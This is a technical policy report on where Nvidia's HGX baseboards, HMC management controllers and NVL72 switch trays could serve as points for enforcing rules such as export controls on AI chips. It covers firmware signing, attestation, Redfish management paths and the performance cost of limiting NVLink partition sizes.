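# Nvidia's HGX baseboards and NVL72 racks as places to enforce rules on AI computing

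## The parts of an AI server and who controls each one

An AI server is a computer that does most of its work on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. AI companies train and run their models on thousands of these servers at a time. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the GPUs. It used to sell them mainly as parts. Other companies designed servers around them, and data center operators bought and ran the servers. Nvidia now also sells larger assemblies, from boards with eight GPUs to whole racks in which 72 GPUs can work as one computer.

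Who makes each part of an AI server matters for policy as well as business. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, smugglers evade the restrictions, and researchers have proposed that the hardware could report its location or stop working without a valid license. These proposals need an enforcement point, meaning a component that can measure or restrict what AI hardware does on behalf of someone other than its operator (the company that runs the machines). The GPU chip is the obvious candidate, but the server has many other programmable parts. Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* lists 66 firmware entries in its sample inventory for the DGX H100, a server that Nvidia sells under its own name.

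### From the rack to the chip

The outermost layer is the rack, a cabinet that holds servers and supplies them with power and often liquid cooling. Server makers or operators have usually assembled racks from many suppliers' parts. Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the NVL72, is more tightly integrated because NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, runs through the whole cabinet. Its compute trays hold the CPUs, GPUs and networking devices, and its switch trays connect the GPUs to one another. Both kinds slide in and out of the rack much like ordinary servers.

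The server is the next layer in. A server maker designs or assembles servers around Nvidia parts, either under its own brand (an OEM, such as Dell or HPE) or for other companies (an ODM, such as Quanta). The parts can pass through several companies before they reach the operator. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server makers and some from resellers, who buy from a few large distributors.

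The host board (or motherboard) carries the main processors and memory and runs the operating system. Server makers did much of their engineering on this board. The largest cloud companies also designed their own host boards and cooling systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *JP Morgan says Nvidia is gearing up to sell entire AI servers*.

The GPUs sit on a separate board, Nvidia's HGX baseboard, which carries eight of them and the switches that link them. A server maker buys the baseboard complete and fits it into its own server. Each GPU comes on a module, a small circuit board that also holds the GPU's memory. Nvidia designs the GPU chip, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, separate from the circuits that do the AI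 arithmetic. Some of these cores make up the GPU System Processor, which communicates with the driver on the server's main processor and can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

| Layer | Who traditionally designed it | Who wrote its firmware | Who administered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | Server maker or operator | Makers of the power, cooling and network equipment | Operator |
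| Server and host board | Server maker, or a large cloud company | Server maker, often starting from a firmware company's code | Operator |
| HGX baseboard | Nvidia | Nvidia | Operator, with the server maker's tools |
| GPU module and chip | Nvidia | Nvidia | Operator, within the settings Nvidia exposes |

The division between Nvidia's part of a server and the server maker's is visible in how administrators update a DGX H100. On what Nvidia calls the motherboard tray, they select individual components, such as the power supplies or the BIOS (the firmware that starts the main processor). For the GPU tray, they must use a single target, HGX_0, whichever GPU component needs the update. Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support* for the newer DGX B300 describes the same split. Nvidia is also the server maker for a DGX, but in a Dell or HPE machine different companies control the two parts.

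### The host BMC

Each of these servers also contains a much smaller computer that manages it, called the baseboard management controller, or host BMC. It keeps running when the main processor is off, so an operator can restart a crashed server remotely. Nvidia says the switch trays of the NVL72 generation also have a BMC because some cloud providers require the equipment that manages a system to be separate from the system itself.

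Operators monitor and command these controllers through Redfish, a standard web interface. On the DGX H100, an administrator can use it to read temperatures and power use, cap the server's power, turn the server off, change what it boots from and install new firmware. A controller can therefore stop any computation on the GPUs by cutting the power, but it can't distinguish forbidden computations from permitted ones.

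The server maker normally supplies the host BMC and its firmware. Dell sells its version as iDRAC. Even on Nvidia's own DGX H100, the sample Redfish output contains entries labeled "Ami", after the firmware company AMI, which suggests that Nvidia built on AMI's code. Redfish is a standard, but server makers implement it differently enough that Nvidia's management software has special handling for Dell, Supermicro and HPE systems, according to Nvidia's *endpoints reference*.

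The GPU part of the system also has a management computer, Nvidia's HGX Management Controller (HMC). *Redfish Aggregation Guidance for Compute Expansion Modules*, from DMTF, the industry association that maintains Redfish, covers the general case of a subsystem that adds computing power to a host.

The operator of a Dell server chooses when to install Nvidia's firmware on the HGX H100 baseboard, and installs it through Dell's controller, the iDRAC. According to Dell's *NVIDIA HGX H100 Baseboard update may fail*, the installation fails if the server is off, because the iDRAC lists the baseboard only when the server is on. Cisco leaves a similar amount of work to its customers. Its September 2026 guide explains how the buyer can configure the BMC, upgrade the firmware and install the GPU software.

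### Firmware, signing keys and roots of trust

Firmware is the low-level software that makes a device work. An operator can replace ordinary software at will, but many devices run only signed firmware. A signature is a number that only the holder of a private signing key can compute for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A component called a root of trust checks the signature before the device runs the firmware, and stops the startup if the signature is wrong. Some roots of trust are inside the chip they protect. Others are separate chips next to it, such as those for the host BMC and the BIOS in the DGX H100.

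Whoever holds the signing key decides what code the device can run, even after someone else has bought it. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect that anyone adding new controls to GPU firmware would need substantial help from the chip's designer.

Sometimes the server's administrator can choose the key. The DGX H100 also checks signatures on the software that starts its operating system, and Nvidia lets the administrator turn this check off, delete the top-level key and enroll a new one. By contrast, the firmware file that Nvidia supplies for the GPU tray of the DGX B300 has "prod-signed" in its name, which indicates a manufacturer's production signature.

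Many devices also have rollback protection. They store a version number and run only firmware with a higher one, so an attacker can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw. However, this doesn't make an operator install the next version.

An attacker with physical access to the machine can also defeat signature checks. In the most common physical attack that Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage during the check. If the device has no defenses against this, the replaced firmware can pass.

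### Measuring, attesting and restricting

A root of trust protects a device locally, and attestation uses it to show a remote party what firmware the device is running. The manufacturer gives each device its own secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. To check a device, the remote party sends it a fresh random number. The device computes a fingerprint of its running firmware and signs it together with the random number, so the remote party knows the reply isn't a recording. The remote party then checks the signature against the certificate and the fingerprint against a list of known good versions. Nvidia publishes its certificates through an online service.

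Attesting, measuring and restricting a GPU are different functions. Proposals for hardware controls often need more than one of them, and a machine that supports one may not support the others.

Measuring means collecting facts about what the GPU is doing, such as its power use or the number of operations it has performed. Some of the instruments already exist. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites a finding from RAND, an American research institute, that Nvidia's H100 has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic to other GPUs and power. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a dishonest operator, because engineers added them for debugging and they can be accessed through firmware interfaces. Because of this weakness, Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tries to infer activity without the counters,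 from how long operations take and how memory behaves. This provides statistical evidence that a GPU has been busy, which is much weaker than a signed statement.

Attestation supplies the signature but covers only a few facts. Nvidia's service for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs attests to the state of the firmware and to whether the GPU's confidential-computing mode is on. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips through the mobile network, points out that the service doesn't report where the GPU is. A smuggled GPU with genuine firmware would therefore pass attestation.

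Restricting a GPU means slowing it, limiting how many others it can connect to, or stopping it altogether. The best-known proposal is a license that expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that would perform operations only while they held a valid cryptographic license. Who may give the order matters much more for restriction than for measurement, because a bad restriction can shut down a data center rather than just misinform a regulator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends caution with any verification tool that doubles as an enforcement tool, and suggests requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action.

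### Why researchers want controls that work after sale

The current round of proposals goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-center AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating license, the license was too. CNAS argued that commercial chips already had much of the machinery for other purposes, and that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure it properly. RAND's study of hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, the source of the point about the H100's counters, came out the same year.

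A new security module only goes into new chips, which delays its effect. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding a feature to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they add another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. Most of the spread in that total comes from their one-to-four-year guess. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without the feature keeps growing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

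This is why there is interest in retrofits, which add a control to hardware already built or deployed, without new silicon. In 2024, CNAS suggested a stopgap firmware update that would give exported chips an early form of operating license. The most recent proposal, by Avellar and Grunewald, is more modest because it would only detect violations and leave the response to officials. They want chip makers to send out firmware that answers timed messages from servers at known locations, so that the delay in the reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server.

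Petrie and Aarne also consider places outside the GPU chip. Firmware on the network card could monitor the traffic between machines. The management controller is another option, especially where it sits on a plug-in module, as in the NVL72, because someone could swap the module without changing the rest of the board. The controller already has information such as power use. But the main flow of data doesn't pass through it, so an operator could more easily feed it false readings.

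### Four tests for an enforcement point

A component that an installer can easily swap in is also one that an operator can easily swap out. More generally, a part can be technically capable of enforcing a rule and still give Nvidia no power to enforce it. Four questions separate the cases:

1. Can the component measure or restrict the GPUs?
2. Does Nvidia decide what code it runs?
3. Can new code reach it after sale?
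4. Is the operator unable to do without it?

The host BMC in a conventional eight-GPU server can measure the server's power use and cut its power, and it can be updated throughout its life. But the server maker decides what code it runs, so Nvidia would need the cooperation of Dell, HPE and every other server maker to put a control there. An Nvidia network card runs Nvidia's code and sits on a network path useful for enforcing rules, but operators can choose a different card. Petrie and Aarne note that Amazon installs its own network cards in its NVL72 systems.

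The GPU's own firmware is the best place to enforce rules because it has the deepest access to the chip, Nvidia supplies it, and no GPU works without it. Adding new code after sale is less certain to work. The firmware can be updated, but the operator normally installs the updates, and an operator who suspects that the next version contains a restriction has a reason to stay on the old one.

These answers assume that Nvidia sells boards and other companies build servers. If Nvidia also supplies the host board, the network card and the controllers around them, an operator has fewer parts to swap and a server maker has less code to write. But the change may be smaller than it looks. Tom's Hardware relayed an unofficial J.P. Morgan report that Nvidia would start shipping fully assembled compute trays, known as Level 10 trays, though the jobs left to its partners still included adding "their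 own BMC and management stack". Integration may move control of these parts from server makers and operators to Nvidia, or it may mostly move the assembly work.

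## The management controller on the HGX baseboard

A server with an HGX baseboard contains both the server maker's host BMC and Nvidia's HMC, which sits on the baseboard next to the GPUs. So Nvidia already has a small computer of its own inside machines that Dell, Cisco and Supermicro sell. How useful it would be for enforcing rules depends on what it can do to the GPUs and who can access it.

The public evidence on both points is incomplete. Nvidia's *Collateral References* lists the full management specification for the eight-GPU Hopper board only by its document number on NVOnline, Nvidia's partner portal. User guides, published code and security notices give some of the details.

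### What is on the board

Nvidia's name for the part of a DGX that holds the HGX baseboard is the GPU tray. Nvidia (2025), in the *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, prints a sample firmware inventory with 50 entries for this tray. The B200 is a GPU of the Blackwell generation, but the sample seems to come from a machine of the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. Its HMC firmware version, HGX-22.10, appears to date from October 2022, and its GPU firmware versions begin with 96 rather than the B200's 97. So the inventory probably shows the layout of a Hopper board:

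| Part | Number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | 8 | Performs the AI calculations |
| NVSwitch | 4 | Connects the GPUs to one another over NVLink |
| HMC | 1 | Manages the board |
| FPGA | 1 | Provides supporting logic on a chip that Nvidia can reconfigure |
| PCIe retimer | 8 | Cleans up and repeats signals on PCIe, the standard link between a server's main processors and its other devices |
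| PCIe switch | 1 | Shares a PCIe link among several devices |
| External root of trust | 15 | Checks the firmware of another chip |

The other 12 entries are for small memories that store data about each GPU and NVSwitch. The roots of trust cover the HMC, the FPGA, the PCIe switch, every GPU and every NVSwitch, but the inventory lists none for the retimers.

For the B200's own tray, Nvidia lists firmware for the same kinds of parts, except for a PCIe switch, which has no entry. The retimers come from Astera Labs, but Nvidia packages the retimer firmware with its own, so a server maker that buys the baseboard gets all of the firmware from Nvidia.

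The newer B300 board seems to include network adapters that server makers previously added as separate cards. In Cisco's guide to a server with eight B300 GPUs, the firmware inventory includes an entry named HGX_FW_ConnectX_0. ConnectX is Nvidia's line of network adapters, and the entry's version number matches the one Cisco gives for the ConnectX-8. The HGX prefix suggests that these adapters are part of Nvidia's board. If so, they are harder for an operator to replace than ordinary network cards. Cisco still treats some other Nvidia network cards in the server as optional.

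### From the operator's network to a GPU

Reading a GPU's power use is a simple example of how the two controllers work together. In Redfish, every device has a path, much like a page on a website. Nvidia's guide for the DGX B300 gives a path that leads through HGX_Baseboard_0 to one of the eight GPUs and then to its power measurements. A request for the third GPU's power use would take this route:

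1. An administrator sends the request to the host BMC over the operator's management network, with a user name and password. The operator decides who can use this network. Cisco's controller, for example, has a firewall that the operator can set to accept only certain addresses.
2. The host BMC checks the password. The path points to the baseboard, so the host BMC forwards the request to the HMC. The server maker chooses this software and could block some requests or leave out the forwarding altogether.
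3. The HMC's software, which Nvidia supplies, finds the right GPU. Nvidia decides which requests this software accepts. According to its DGX guides, the HMC doesn't support three of the usual restart and shutdown commands "for security reasons".
4. The HMC sends a short message to the GPU, and the GPU's firmware returns the reading. Nvidia controls the software at both ends.
5. The HMC puts the number into a Redfish reply, and the host BMC passes it to the administrator.

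In Nvidia's sample reply, the GPU is using 64.388 watts and has a limit of 700 watts, which the administrator can set anywhere from 200 to 1,000 watts. These numbers probably come from an older guide, because 700 watts is the H100's rating.

*Redfish Aggregation*, a public document from the open-source BMC software project OpenBMC, describes the forwarding in the second step. The host BMC adds a prefix to the names of the second controller's resources, so an administrator can request them in the same way as the host BMC's own. The second controller needs no changes, but the forwarding is off by default, so the company that builds the host BMC's software has to turn it on. Server makers can also buy this kind of software. AMI sells an add-on that extends a host BMC's functions to GPU boards, and advertises that the add-on has passed Nvidia's validation tests. Such tests give Nvidia some influence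 over the host BMC, though much less than writing the code would.

Nvidia also uses OpenBMC. Phoronix's *Even NVIDIA Has Jumped Big On The Open-Source OpenBMC Train* (2024) reports that two Nvidia engineers gave a talk about adapting it for the company's platforms, and that Nvidia has put documentation for its version on GitHub. Outsiders can therefore study some of the software that the HMC probably runs. They may not be able to install a modified version, because the HMC's root of trust checks the firmware.

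Published code also shows part of the fourth step. Aghera (2025), an Nvidia engineer, added code to the OpenBMC file *OcpMctpVdm.cpp* to read a GPU's temperature over MCTP, a standard way for chips inside a server to exchange management messages. Nvidia has its own set of these messages, called NSM. gBMC's *Overview of nsmtool*, a page in Google's repository of BMC software, divides them into discovery, telemetry, diagnostics and configuration. A log in *Correct event supported check in nsmEventConfig*, by Yadav, another Nvidia engineer, shows the program that handles NSM messages running on an HMC. Aghera tested the temperature code on a GB200 system, and the machine name in Yadav's log also suggests a rack system rather than an eight-GPU board. A power reading on an HGX baseboard probably works the same way, but this is an inference.

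The reply containing the reading passes through the host BMC as plain text, so a dishonest server maker, or an operator who had taken over the host BMC, could change 700 watts to 70. Attestation would avoid this problem, because the host BMC doesn't have the GPU's secret key and couldn't sign an altered statement.

Setting a power limit involves the host BMC even more. On a DGX, the administrator writes a policy there that divides a power budget among the main processors, the memory and the GPUs. Nvidia's template has a maximum budget of 6,000 watts, with 70% for the GPUs. Eight GPUs would share 4,200 watts, or 525 watts each if the host BMC divided it equally. Nvidia's guide shows where to read each GPU's limit afterward, but it doesn't describe the messages that carry the limit to the GPUs. The host BMC presumably passes the new limit to the HMC, which passes it to the GPUs.

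### What the HMC can read and change

Nvidia's guides mostly describe what an administrator can do through the host BMC, and they don't always specify which controller performs each task. For firmware measurements, the best clue is a specification for GPU boards from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data center hardware. The specification has a section of required commands for SPDM, a standard that lets one device verify another's identity and firmware. Aghera describes Nvidia's temperature messages as an extension of this specification, so Nvidia's boards probably support at least some of the rest of it.

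| Function | What the documents show | What they only suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the inventory | An administrator can list the firmware version of each part of the board | The HMC collects the list from the other chips |
| Read temperatures | Redfish reports include the GPU tray's sensors | The HMC asks each GPU for its temperature, as Aghera's code does |
| Read power use | Redfish gives the power use and limit of each GPU, and the total for the board | The HMC gets the figures through NSM messages |
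| Read errors | The HMC has its own event log and journal, and Nvidia's debugging tool also collects NVLink logs | The HMC can run further diagnostics on the GPUs |
| Read firmware measurements | Nvidia's debugging tool collects certificates through Redfish | The HMC can request signed measurements through SPDM |
| Reset devices | The host BMC can restart the whole server, but the HMC doesn't support three restart and shutdown commands | The HMC could reset a single GPU |
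| Limit power | The host BMC accepts a power budget for the GPUs | The HMC applies the limit to each GPU |
| Update firmware | One package updates the whole GPU tray | The HMC distributes the contents to the other chips |
| Change other settings | NSM has a category of configuration messages | The HMC could turn some GPU features on or off |

The documented functions help a data center keep its machines running. For example, the HMC can report that a GPU is too hot or that a link has failed, even when the server's operating system has crashed. None of these functions reveals what the GPU is computing, which a regulator would want to know. The last row is the most interesting for enforcement, because a configuration message could in principle restrict a GPU in ways that a power limit can't. But the public description of NSM names this category without listing its settings.

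### The boundary between the two controllers

The HMC normally has no outside network connection of its own. The clearest evidence is how Nvidia's debugging tool collects logs from an HGX B200 baseboard. The tool logs in to the host BMC and then sends its traffic to the HMC through an encrypted tunnel, which it would probably not need if operators could connect to the HMC directly. The operator has to provide the host BMC's password, and the server maker has to support this kind of forwarding.

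Two industry presentations show the same arrangement for GPU boards in general. In DMTF's slides on using the standard for GPUs, only the server's main controller has a network link. In the example in *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025), that controller has two Ethernet interfaces and the board's controller has none. Raineri works for Dell and Ramachandran for Microsoft, so they see the design from the server maker's and the operator's side.

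The host BMC connects to the operator's network. Nvidia's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)* tells DGX H100 owners to connect the BMC's port to their own local network. An outside party such as Nvidia or a regulator could therefore reach the HMC only if the operator allowed it. The HMC could also send reports out only if the host BMC and the operator's network passed them on.

However, control of the host BMC isn't supposed to give an operator full control of the HMC. In March 2025, the US government's National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2024-0114 Detail* (2025), which describes a flaw in the HMC on eight-GPU Hopper boards that might let someone with administrative access to the BMC access the HMC as an administrator. Nvidia reported the flaw, and would have had no reason to call it a vulnerability if host administrators were meant to have that access. Six months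 later, *CVE-2025-23337* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, described the same problem for the GB200, GB300 and B300.

These two flaws are good evidence that Nvidia intends the boundary to protect the HMC from the server's own administrator, as an enforcement point would require. They are also evidence that the boundary has failed in two generations of hardware. Both notices list code execution and data tampering as possible consequences. An operator who exploited such a flaw might be able to falsify the HMC's readings or remove a restriction from it.

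DMTF's general guidance for these boards also separates the two controllers. DMTF expects the host BMC to copy the board's sensors, logs and commands into its own Redfish listing, including any commands the board's manufacturer has added. It doesn't expect the host BMC to expose the board's user accounts, because it considers them internal to the system. The host BMC might instead use those accounts to manage its own credentials for talking to the board.

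### The same board in a DGX and in other servers

In a DGX, Nvidia supplies the software on both sides of this boundary, so it can add a feature that depends on both controllers working together and send it to owners as a firmware update. For example, version 24.07.12 of the DGX H100's host BMC firmware let administrators create, modify and delete power policies through Redfish, according to Nvidia's release notes. In another company's server, Nvidia could change only the HMC's software, and the server maker would have to write or buy the matching software for the host BMC.

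On Cisco's server with the B300 board, for example, the Redfish listing has separate entries for the Cisco BMC and the HGX BMC, which is another name for the HMC. An administrator can read the HMC's event log and the baseboard's firmware versions through Cisco's controller. Cisco also distributes the GPU firmware in a bundle with its own BMC and BIOS updates, so customers get Nvidia's baseboard code from Cisco and install it with Cisco's tools.

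In the Redfish listing for Cisco's server, the host system is named "DGX", which is Nvidia's name for its own servers. This suggests that Cisco's controller software shares some code with Nvidia's, perhaps through a common supplier such as AMI. Cisco releases its own versions, so shared code doesn't give Nvidia control over them, but it could make it easier for Cisco to adopt a feature that Nvidia had already built for the DGX.

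Server makers also differ in how they present the baseboard. Under DMTF's April 2025 guidance, the host BMC should merge the GPUs into its record for the whole server. Cisco's September 2026 guide still shows the baseboard as a separate system, as do Nvidia's guides. Raineri and Ramachandran give an example of two vendors that organize the same information differently, and ask which one is correct. Some details can also be missing. In Cisco's sample output, the main record for the baseboard gives its model as "NA" and has no processor count, so Cisco tells administrators to count the GPUs elsewhere. Anyone monitoring GPUs across many brands of server would have to allow for these differences.

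Supermicro's recent host BMCs use the AST2600, a management chip from the Taiwanese company ASPEED. The chip has two Arm processor cores and can act as a root of trust. Nvidia makes neither this chip nor the server around it, so the HMC is the management computer that Nvidia controls.

On Dell's servers, the iDRAC can't list the baseboard while the server is off. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on failed baseboard updates says this is intended behavior. Either the HMC has no power or the iDRAC can't use it in that state. This gap hardly matters for monitoring computation, because GPUs can't compute without power, but it matters more for tracking where chips are. A smuggler could move a server while it was off, and the baseboard couldn't report anything until someone turned the server back on.

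### Applying the four tests to the HMC

The HMC can measure and restrict GPUs, but only crudely. Power use roughly indicates how busy a GPU is. The GPU in Nvidia's sample was using less than a tenth of its limit, so it was probably idle. But power use alone wouldn't show whether a busy GPU was training an AI model or simulating the weather. A power limit would slow every program on the GPU, but it wouldn't stop any of them, because the lowest setting in the sample is 200 watts. Cutting the server's power would stop them, but the host BMC handles that.

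Nvidia decides what code the HMC runs, whichever company built the server, and this is the HMC's main advantage over the host BMC. However, Nvidia also decides what firmware the GPUs run, and that firmware has to carry out any command the HMC sends to a GPU. The HMC mainly adds a single place from which to observe all eight GPUs and the switches, independently of the server's operating system.

Nvidia can release new HMC software after the hardware is sold, in the same package as new GPU firmware. The GPU tray updates as a unit, so an operator who wants a fix for the GPUs has to accept the new HMC software too. But Nvidia can't send the package directly to the machine. The operator has to download it from Nvidia's support portal.

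An operator may be able to do without the HMC. It is part of the baseboard, so nobody can swap it for another company's controller as they could with a plug-in card, but an operator can isolate it by blocking requests at the host BMC or on the management network. The GPUs would probably keep working. Nvidia's release notes for the DGX H100 list a fault, since fixed, in which the HMC sometimes wasn't visible after the host BMC restarted, and they don't mention any effect on the GPUs.

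The effect of isolating the HMC would depend on the rule. If the HMC had to report to a regulator, an operator could stop the reports by blocking the connection, although the regulator might notice they were missing. Blocking the connection would work less well against a control that lowered the GPUs' power limit whenever a license expired, because the HMC couldn't receive a new license while cut off. Nvidia's guides don't describe any such function.

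## What an NVL72 rack adds

In an NVL72 rack, the GPUs depend on Nvidia's software in one more place than on an HGX baseboard. They can exchange data over NVLink only through separate switch trays, and each switch tray is a small computer running Nvidia's operating system. A rule built into that operating system could limit how many GPUs work together, whichever company designed and assembled the compute trays.

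### Trays, power and cooling

The rack comes in two generations. The first, the GB200 and the slightly newer GB300, combines Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's Grace CPUs. The second, Vera Rubin, combines Rubin GPUs with Vera CPUs, and Nvidia says it is ramping into full production. Most figures for the first generation come from Nvidia's *Hardware*, a page about the DGX GB200, and most for the second come from *Vera Rubin*, an analysis by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The speeds are one-way, in gigabytes per second (GB/s).

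| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 18 |
| In each compute tray | 4 GPUs, 2 CPUs | 4 GPUs, 2 CPUs |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 9 |
| Switch chips in each switch tray | 2 | 4 |
| NVLink speed per GPU | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| External network speed per GPU | 50 GB/s | 200 GB/s |
| Power use of the rack | About 120 kW | 180 to 220 kW |
| Cooling of the compute trays | Liquid for the CPUs and GPUs, air for most other parts | Liquid only |

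Power shelves in the rack convert the building's supply to direct current at about 50 volts, and a metal bar carries it to the trays. When the GB200 came out, many data centers couldn't support more than 100 kW in a single rack, so Nvidia also offered a version that spread the 72 GPUs over two racks. Vera Rubin has no two-rack version, although Nvidia will also sell Rubin GPUs on eight-GPU HGX boards.

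### The management computers

A DGX GB200 rack contains five kinds of computer that manage the hardware rather than run customers' programs. The counts below assume one HMC in each compute tray.

| Computer | Number | What it does | Who supplies its software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host BMC of a compute tray | 18 | Turns the tray on and off and reads its sensors | Nvidia in a DGX, otherwise the server maker or a large cloud company |
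| HMC | 18 | Manages the GPU part of the tray | Nvidia |
| BMC of a BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor | 36 | Manages the card | Nvidia |
| BMC of a switch tray | 9 | Manages the tray's hardware and attests its firmware | Nvidia |
| Main processor of a switch tray | 9 | Configures and monitors the NVLink network | Nvidia |

An NVL72 rack has 90 management computers for its 72 GPUs. Two ordinary Ethernet switches at the top of the rack connect the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to the operator's management network.

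According to Chu and colleagues, most large cloud companies replace the BlueField card with their own design or a cheaper Nvidia card, and they usually design their own management modules. They have less freedom with Vera Rubin. They can still redesign the compute tray's BlueField, power and management modules, but each replacement has to match the dimensions of Nvidia's version.

The HMC may also be moving. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) described a planned Rubin tray in which the HMC and the host BMC shared a small plug-in module. Nvidia has since dropped that tray. If the final design kept the arrangement, the HMC would be on a module that cloud companies can redesign, and it's unclear whether Nvidia would require them to keep the HMC.

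The switch trays are more consistently Nvidia's own. The sample output in Nvidia's switch manual lists Nvidia as the manufacturer of both the BMC software and the roots of trust.

### How 72 GPUs become one machine

Each GPU in a GB200 rack has 18 NVLink connections, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, and each switch chip has 72 ports, one for each GPU. Any GPU can therefore reach any other through a single switch chip. The connections run through cartridges of copper cable at the back of the rack.

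Each compute tray runs its own copy of Linux, so without further software the rack would be 18 separate computers. Nvidia's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) describes how they come to share their GPU memory:

1. The switch trays start and load NVOS, Nvidia's Linux-based operating system for switches, which Nvidia installs at the factory.
2. The operator turns on a program called the NMX-Controller on one of the nine switch trays and selects the type of rack.
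3. One part of the controller, the Subnet Manager, finds the GPUs and switches, gives their ports addresses, and programs the routes that data will take.
4. Another part, the Fabric Manager, works with the GPU driver on each compute tray to join the GPUs into one memory network.
5. A service called IMEX runs on every compute tray and tells programs where to find the memory they share with other trays. These messages travel over ordinary Ethernet, while the data itself travels over NVLink.

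A program can then directly use the memory of a GPU in another tray. The operator does the setup, but Nvidia wrote the software for every step.

The controller also records the slot of every GPU and the 64-bit number each GPU was given during manufacturing. It identifies the rack by a serial number stored in a small memory chip on the cable cartridge.

### Partitions and what a limit would need

An operator may not want all 72 GPUs to share memory, for example when it rents parts of a rack to different customers. NVOS therefore lets an administrator divide the rack into partitions. On the GB200, a partition can have from one to 72 GPUs, and each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time (Nvidia, 2025). The controller gives the GPUs in a partition a common key and sets up routes only among them. GPUs with different keys can't communicate over NVLink. Setting up a partition takes a few seconds.

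A limit on group size could use the same mechanism, but the operator currently controls that mechanism. By default, the rack starts with all 72 GPUs in one partition, and Nvidia's *High-Speed Fabric Management* lists the commands that let an administrator create, change and delete partitions. To enforce a limit, Nvidia would have to change NVOS so that the controller refused to create a partition above a certain size, perhaps unless the operator had a signed license. Changing the default wouldn't be enough, because the administrator could change it back. Nvidia's guides don't describe any such limit.

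Because the controller has each GPU's manufacturing number, a limit could apply only to certain GPUs, such as those sold to a particular country. A remote party would also want to know that the limit was in place. The BMC in each switch tray can attest the firmware behind the tray's roots of trust, but that attestation may not cover NVOS itself, which is stored on the tray's disk.

The rule would also have to define what counts as a GPU. Nvidia originally called the Vera Rubin rack the NVL144, because each of its 72 GPU packages contains two computing chips. In December 2025 Nvidia went back to counting packages. A limit of eight GPUs would have meant four packages when Nvidia counted chips, but eight when it counted packages.

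### An example with groups of four and eight

If a regulator limited a GB200 rack to groups of eight GPUs, the rack would have nine groups of two compute trays each. With a limit of four, it would have 18 groups of one tray each. Every GPU would calculate as fast as before and could still reach the other groups over the external network, but at 50 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s.

Suppose a job requires every GPU to send 900 megabytes in each round, spread evenly over the other 71 GPUs. With the whole rack on NVLink, this takes one millisecond. In a group of eight, only seven of the 71 recipients are on NVLink, so each GPU has to send the other 64 a total of 811 megabytes over the external network, which takes 16.2 milliseconds. In a group of four, 68 recipients are outside the group, and sending their data takes 17.2 milliseconds. The choice between four and eight hardly matters for this job, because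 about 90% of the data already has to leave a group of eight.

The effect on the whole job depends on how much of its time the GPUs originally spent communicating:

| Share of time originally spent communicating | Total time with groups of eight | Total time with groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 times as long | 4.2 times as long |
| 2% | 1.3 times as long | 1.3 times as long |
| 0% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

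These shares are illustrative, and the slowdowns are close to the worst case because engineers would try to put the GPUs that exchange the most data in the same group and have GPUs calculate while data is in transit. The slowdowns would also be smaller on Vera Rubin, where the external network is nine times slower than NVLink rather than 18 times. On that hardware, the job in the first row would take about 2.4 times as long with groups of eight and 2.5 times as long with groups of four.

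### Which workloads would lose most

Large mixture-of-experts models would probably lose the most. These models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. The experts are on different GPUs, so every GPU frequently has to send data to many others. Nvidia advertises the rack's all-to-all connections for this traffic.

Memory would be a second problem for the largest models. A GB300 GPU has 288 gigabytes, so a group of four has about 1.2 terabytes and a group of eight about 2.3, compared with 20.7 for the whole rack. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, wouldn't fit in a group of four, and a group of eight would have little room left for the data the model needs while it runs.

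The limit would hardly affect smaller models that fit in one group or large batches of independent jobs. It may also hardly affect prefill, the first phase of answering a request, when a model processes the user's prompt. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia designed a chip for this phase, the Rubin CPX, without NVLink. Each chip can hold some of the model's layers and pass only its results to the next chip, so the external network is fast enough. Nvidia has since reconsidered some of its plans for the CPX, but the design is still good evidence that prefill can run without NVLink.

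Training the largest models falls in between. It uses many racks, so engineers already have to divide the work between NVLink and the slower external network. With groups of eight GPUs, they would have to divide it more finely and accept some loss of speed. The limit would make this training more expensive but would not prevent it, because a rack with the limit would resemble nine HGX servers, and AI companies trained very large models on eight-GPU servers before the NVL72 existed.

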